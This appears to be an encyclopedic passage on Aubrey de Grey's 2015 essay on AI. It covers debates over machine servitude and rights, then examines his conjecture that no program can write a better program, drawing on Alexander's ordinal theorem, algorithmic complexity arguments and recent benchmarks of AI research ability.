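The neuroscientist Kate Jeffery started from de Grey's premise but ended up describing the kind of machine he wants to avoid. She said the only rational reason to want thinking machines is to improve people's lives, so they should do the tasks people would prefer not to do. She thought they would need to recognize emotions and have their own to work among people, and would need curiosity and creativity for people to get the full benefit of their memory and intelligence. But a creative machine might begin to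 imagine being free, and to resent having been made purely to serve. Jeffery suggested that designers might have to program in blind devotion, rather like a religion.

Whether de Grey can avoid this depends on the work. A robot that mines coal or serves hamburgers probably needs little insight into people, but one that looks after a confused, frightened patient needs a lot, and a fixed list of methods probably wouldn't be enough. People may have to either build something like Jeffery's machine for that kind of work or keep doing it themselves.

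John Markoff, a technology reporter at *The New York Times*, objected to servants because of their effect on the master. He recalled Hegel's view that slavery dehumanizes both sides, and argued that designers should aim to create colleagues. He said the Romans let Greek slaves do their thinking for them and soon could not think independently, and that people who rely on satellite navigation may be losing their sense of direction. This is less of a problem with minions than with inventive machines. People who leave a chore like mopping to a minion lose some practice at it, but they still have to invent methods themselves if machines cannot.

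De Grey's definition of awareness leaves out feeling, but Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, connected the two. In the passage MIRI printed, he suggested that an animal can suffer partly because it has goals and needs that can be thwarted. He asked whether a human-level AI would suffer if people frustrated its every attempt to reach its goals, even if it could not feel physical pain. He suspected that nobody would know until they encountered one. A minion is simpler than the machine Shanahan had in mind, but it would have goals, and its list would thwart some of them. If frustration alone can be a kind of suffering, a minion might suffer when it "knows" a better method but isn't allowed to use it.

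Yudkowsky did not think silicon-based intelligence should be the slave of carbon-based intelligence forever. One of the futures he described was a civilization of "marvelously strange intelligences", most of them happy most of the time. He wanted to get the goals of the first sufficiently advanced AI right so that a future like this would be possible. De Grey thinks such differences between minds make it impossible to judge what they owe each other. Yudkowsky evidently thought such different minds could live together well, but he did not explain what rights each would have.

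At least five contributors besides de Grey took up Brockman's question about civil rights. Schank rejected such rights outright, and CSER records that the geneticist George Church considered how human rights might apply to AIs. In *Can Submarines Swim?* (2015), the writer William Poundstone doubted that machines would ever have a practical reason to want rights. But he thought hobbyists and "machine rights" organizations would build human-like machines anyway, because people build almost anything that is possible and reasonably cheap. De Grey makes a similar claim about any technology that somebody finds desirable.

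The artist Matthew Ritchie asked Edge readers what rights and responsibilities thinking systems should have, and noted that American courts had already treated corporations as individuals. Courts gave corporations legal rights without deciding that corporations have feelings, so legal rights for machines look easier to settle than de Grey suggests. The precedent does not help answer his moral question of what people owe a machine for its own sake.

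Moshe Hoffman, a researcher at Harvard, gave Edge a satirical answer in which AIs develop rights as people did. They forbid anyone to take a machine offline but let a disabled one run out of battery. They give special rights to descendants of machines designed by Steve Jobs, supposedly because they are fast, but deny those rights to faster PCs. Hoffman's serious claim was that individual incentives explain such oddities better than souls, consciousness or a social contract do. If he was right, people and machines could develop a working system of rights without agreeing on its principles. De Grey would have reason to find this unsatisfying, because a bargain tends to favor whoever can make demands, and a suffering minion would have no approved way to complain.

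### How people received the essay

De Grey's essay attracted little attention, and nobody appears to have published a reply to it. MIRI's selection of 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers omits him despite his training and early career in computing, perhaps because Edge introduced him as a gerontologist. MIRI said it did not mean to imply that computer professionals were uniquely qualified to make predictions about AI. Edge also lists selections that *El Mundo*, *La Nación*, *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the Italian magazine *Nova* ran in January 2015, and none includes him.

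## Can a program write a better program? De Grey's conjecture, 2015 to 2026

De Grey offers no proof, but he suspects that there is a still undiscovered measure of complexity by which no program can ever write a program better than itself. He adds that the new program may have to be simpler than the program that wrote it "in a precisely quantifiable sense".

On a strong reading of the conjecture, no program can write a program that is better than itself at anything. On a weaker reading, which fits De Grey's wording, the new program cannot rank above its writer on one particular measure but may still be better in other ways. De Grey concludes that recursive self-improvement is impossible, but this follows from the weaker reading only if a machine has to rise on that measure to become more capable.

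The strong reading is false. Take a chess program that looks four moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move. With about 30 legal moves per turn, it examines 810,000 lines of play, which takes less than a second at a million lines per second. Suppose it can also print a copy of itself with the four changed to a five. The copy examines about 24 million lines in 24 seconds and generally plays better chess. It can then print a program that looks six moves ahead, but that program needs 12 minutes per move, and the next needs six hours. The improvement is real, but it soon stops being useful because none of these programs is better than the last at finding improvements.

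Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives a more realistic example of the same pattern. A programmer can take a program that makes other programs run faster and run it on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second another 3%, and after a few more passes it stops improving.

A few lines of code can even print every possible program, starting with the shortest. The output will eventually include programs better than any that people have written. But there are 10<sup>200</sup> ways to fill 100 characters from a set of 100 symbols, nearly all of them useless, and the code has no way to identify the good ones. A useful version of the conjecture therefore has to be about programs that contain some information about what they write.

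### The halting problem

De Grey draws an analogy with the halting problem, which is to predict whether a given program will stop on a given input. Turing proved by contradiction that no program can always do this. If a program H could, a programmer could use it to write a program D that reads a program's text and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text. If H predicts that it would stop, D runs forever. Otherwise, D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H would be wrong, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

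Rice's theorem later extended this limit from whether a program stops to any non-trivial property of what programs do. For example, no program can tell, for every program it is given, whether that program will play chess well. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove a similar limit for self-improvement: no procedure can decide in every case whether a change to a program is an improvement.

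This understandably made de Grey suspect a deeper barrier, but a self-improving machine doesn't have to assess every possible change. If it can assess only one rewrite in a thousand, it can throw away the other 999. Human programmers work under the same theorems and improve programs every day. De Grey's verifier at Man-Made Minions would have been useful for the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem that counts against de Grey's 2009 suspicion that the changing part of a program is always tiny. They construct a kind of program that contains a complete description of itself and can alter any part of it, including the part that makes the alterations. Such a program can turn into any other program through a finite series of rewrites. The theorem shows that a program can replace all of its own code, but it does not guarantee that the rewrites will be improvements.

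### Earlier attempts to find a limit

De Grey regretted that, to his knowledge, nobody was really working on such a measure, but a few people had worked on something close to it. Yampolskiy's survey, which appeared a month after the essay, describes results that Matt Mahoney had posted in 2008 and 2010 using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. A million digits of pi have low complexity because a short program can calculate them, while a million random digits have high complexity.

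Algorithmic complexity behaves almost exactly as de Grey wanted. If program P prints program Q, then a description of P plus the instruction "run this" also describes Q, so Q can be more complex than P by at most the length of that instruction. Mahoney applied the idea to a chain of programs in which each writes the next. The first program and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 binary digits, are enough to describe the millionth program, so a million generations of self-improvement would add almost no complexity.

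But complexity in this sense has little to do with ability. A program that followed every line of chess to the end of the game would be short, and it would play perfectly if it had enough time. Pasting a million random characters into a bad chess program would make it far more complex but no better at chess. In Mahoney's own model, a program can keep improving forever while its complexity hardly rises.

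Yampolskiy also sketched a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a machine cannot solve some problem but can rewrite itself into a machine that can. The rewriting is then a step in solving the problem, so the original machine could solve it all along, which contradicts the assumption. But by this reasoning, a child who will one day learn calculus can already do calculus. The argument counts whatever a machine might eventually do as something it can do now, so it excludes the kind of improvement people care about.

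Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, had taken a different approach in answering the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had argued that AI would lead to an intelligence explosion if people built it by an "extendible method", one they could easily improve to get more intelligent systems. McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, held that no such method exists unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly. Most computer scientists think this is false. For example, a computer can quickly check that a delivery route is shorter than 100 miles, but nobody knows a method that always finds such a route quickly when there are hundreds of stops.

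Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, and Anna Salamon replied that McDermott had asked too much of an extendible method. His version required each new program to quickly solve every problem of a certain size in a very hard class. An intelligence explosion requires only that machines outperform people by a wide margin. A machine can plan delivery routes much better than people do without ever finding the shortest one. Muehlhauser sent this reply to McDermott and reported that McDermott agreed with it. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes a broader case against arguments like McDermott's, partly by arguing that a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionately large reward.

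### Alexander's theorem

The closest match to what de Grey asked for is a proof by Samuel Alexander, who worked at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Alexander defined a measure of machine intelligence and showed that, under certain conditions, a machine must rank above any machine it creates. He gave the full proof in 2019 and a more accessible version in 2020.

The measure starts with programs that do nothing except print other programs. Alexander gives each one a rank, which is the smallest number greater than the ranks of all the programs it prints:

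- `End` stops at once and prints nothing, so its rank is 0.
- `Print('End')` prints a program of rank 0, so its rank is 1.
- `Print('Print('End')')` prints a program of rank 1, so its rank is 2.

A program could run forever, printing first `End`, then `Print('End')`, then the program of rank 2, and so on. Its rank would have to be greater than every whole number. Ordinals are numbers that continue the count past the whole numbers, and this program's rank is the first infinite ordinal, ω (omega). A program that prints this one has rank ω + 1, and more sophisticated programs reach ω × 2, ω<sup>2</sup> and far beyond. A program that prints a copy of itself has no rank, because its rank would have to be greater than itself.

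A machine's score is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of all the programs that it knows to have ranks. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) argues that raising this score takes pattern-matching, creativity and an ability to generalize. Going from ω to ω + 1 and ω + 2 only takes repeating the same step. Reaching ω × 2 requires noticing the pattern and writing a program that continues it forever, and each later stage requires a new idea.

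Suppose that a machine X creates a machine Y. X knows Y's code, and it knows that Y is truthful, meaning that everything Y knows is true. The proof in Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, then runs as follows:

1. From Y's code, X can write a program P that prints every ranked program Y would ever name if somebody told it to go on naming them forever. X doesn't have to run P.
2. Because X knows that Y is truthful, it knows that everything P prints really has a rank. So it knows that P has a rank too.
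3. P's rank is greater than that of anything Y can name, which makes it equal to Y's score.
4. X's score has to be greater than the rank of any program X knows to have one, including P. So X scores higher than Y.

Such a chain of machines must therefore end, because a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever. The first step down from ω, for example, has to land on a whole number, and if that number is a million, at most a million steps remain. The theorem also covers a machine that modifies itself, provided it knows beforehand the result's code and that the result is truthful. Alexander argues that letting Y learn from the world after its creation does not avoid the problem, because one could tell X everything Y has observed and compare them again.

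This is a true version of de Grey's weak reading, but its conditions matter a great deal. Alexander's machines know every logical consequence of what they know and have unlimited time to list those consequences. He points out that Y may be much faster than X and better at solving problems, so the descendants may look more capable while their mathematical knowledge shrinks. A machine that designs a vaccine in an afternoon is more useful, and potentially more dangerous, than one with a higher score that takes a century.

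Alexander also found a way around the theorem. If two machines each write half of Y's code and keep their halves secret from each other, neither knows all of the code, and Y may score higher than both. But if one ancestor created both machines and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, Y still scores lower than the ancestor. Alexander compares this to a principle associated with Darwin, that no line of organisms can go on forever with only one parent in each generation.

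In practice the theorem is easier to avoid, because a designer rarely knows that its creation is truthful. Language models make mathematical mistakes, and nobody can prove that the next one won't. A machine designing a better successor could test a candidate on 10,000 problems and accept it if it did well. The theorem would not apply, because passing a test doesn't prove truthfulness. It therefore mainly limits machines that require certainty about their successors. This is a problem for friendly AI, because a careful machine has more reason than a careless one to require that certainty.

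Neither of Alexander's papers cites de Grey. Alexander started from other researchers' attempts to measure machine intelligence, and he had proved a weaker form of the result in a 2013 dissertation, before de Grey wrote his essay. De Grey does not seem to have returned to the conjecture in public since 2015. In 2018 he told Deigin that AI might defeat ageing before biologists did, which would require very capable machines but not necessarily recursive self-improvement.

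### Learning from the outside world

De Grey expected the objection that programs can use outside information to improve themselves. One of his two answers was that this "really only delivers far-less-scary iterative self-improvement", in which a machine gains abilities but keeps making decisions in the same way.

He gives no reason for this, and his own definitions count against it. Improvement is recursive if it changes the machine's algorithms for deciding what to do, no matter where the idea for the change came from. A robot that reads a textbook on planning and rewrites its planning program has used outside information to improve recursively.

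Evolution is an older example. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann considered whether machines could build machines more complex than themselves. Zhang and colleagues quote his conclusion that there is a "critical size" below which each generation is simpler than the last, and above which the process can "become explosive". He showed how a machine could carry a description of itself and copy it into its offspring. Random changes to the description would pass to later generations, and the useful ones would tend to survive. In animals, the information about which changes were useful came from the environment. Through this selection, the nervous systems of worm-like ancestors eventually became human brains, which are much better at deciding what to do.

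De Grey's answer is partly right, since today's systems depend heavily on outside information. Zhang and colleagues report that language models that revise their own work without such information usually stop improving after a few rounds, and sometimes get worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that rewrites its own code, depends on scores from tests that people designed. But the agent uses those scores to change how it does its tasks, so the improvement is at least partly recursive, although its language model stays the same.

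AI systems can now do much of the work of building better AI systems. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well 20 models designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The eight tasks included choosing training data, training language models and making models resist harmful prompts. Each model had 40 hours on one specialized processor and described its experiments to a separate AI agent, which wrote and ran the code. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, so it could match the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

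The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into an existing forecasting model, and the estimated chance that better research judgment alone would set off runaway improvement rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. The quality of the models' final results had doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up. When the researchers hid the scoring method from two of the models on four tasks, those models' efficiency fell by roughly half. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a truly new component, but none of the human experts' submissions did either.

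In these tests the models improved small systems built for the purpose, and none of them retrained itself. AI companies' own research comes closer to recursion, and Jaffe and Sherburn note reports that AI already automates a large amount of it. Suppose a model chooses the data and writes the training code for its successor, while people set the goal, approve the plan and pay for the computers. The successor makes decisions differently and may do the same job better for the model after it. This is recursive by De Grey's definition, because each round can improve the algorithms that carry out the next. His conjecture also covers it, since it concerns any program that a program writes. The steps are much like Dietterich's recipe for an intelligence explosion.

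Human involvement makes the process less autonomous but doesn't make it iterative. Yampolskiy called such a mixture of people and machines "indirect" recursive improvement, though he was reluctant to call it self-improvement while the people themselves stayed the same. De Grey had said in 2009 that human involvement would drastically limit the speed. Thorstad (2022) explains why in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps can go faster and the rest can't, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Likewise, if people's decisions take up 10 days of a 100-day research cycle, using AI to speed up the other steps can't bring the cycle below 10 days. But a company in a hurry could remove this limit by handing the decisions over to AI.

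Thorstad's more lasting objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, computer chips kept improving at about the same rate only because the industry did vastly more research. The progress it got from a given amount of research fell by a factor of eighteen. If AI research goes the same way, each generation of machines will face a harder problem than the one before. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* describes a METR test that provides some evidence of this difficulty. Six models, all older than Opus 5, worked alone with budgets of up to $10,000 on a project that had already absorbed about $250,000 of human effort. The better ones improved it by 1% to 1.5%, and the rest made no real progress. Zhang and colleagues judged in August 2026 that no system in use had convincingly improved its own ability to improve. These are reasons to expect recursive improvement to be slow,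 a more modest and better supported claim than de Grey's.

### Running out of things to learn

De Grey's other answer is that learning from the world is "inherently self-limiting", because machines as smart as humanity "won't have any new information to learn". He confuses being as smart as humanity with knowing everything. Humanity still learns new things by building telescopes and running experiments, and a machine could do the same.

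Mathematicians can make discoveries without new observations. The Kepler conjecture, from 1611, holds that equal balls can't be packed more densely than grocers stack oranges. It followed from axioms that mathematicians had used for generations, but nobody proved it until 1998, when Thomas Hales did so using long computer calculations. The referees said they were 99% certain that the proof was correct, and in 2014 Hales's team finished a version in which a computer had checked every step. A machine as smart as Hales could also make discoveries without new observations.

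In a technical sense, Hales's proof contains almost no new information. A short program could have found a proof by checking every possible proof in order of length, so the first one it found would have tiny algorithmic complexity. De Grey may have had something like this in mind. But that program might have run for longer than the age of the universe, and people learned a great deal from getting an answer in 1998. De Grey's own discovery about colouring the plane, three years after the essay, also came from working out the consequences of what mathematicians already knew.
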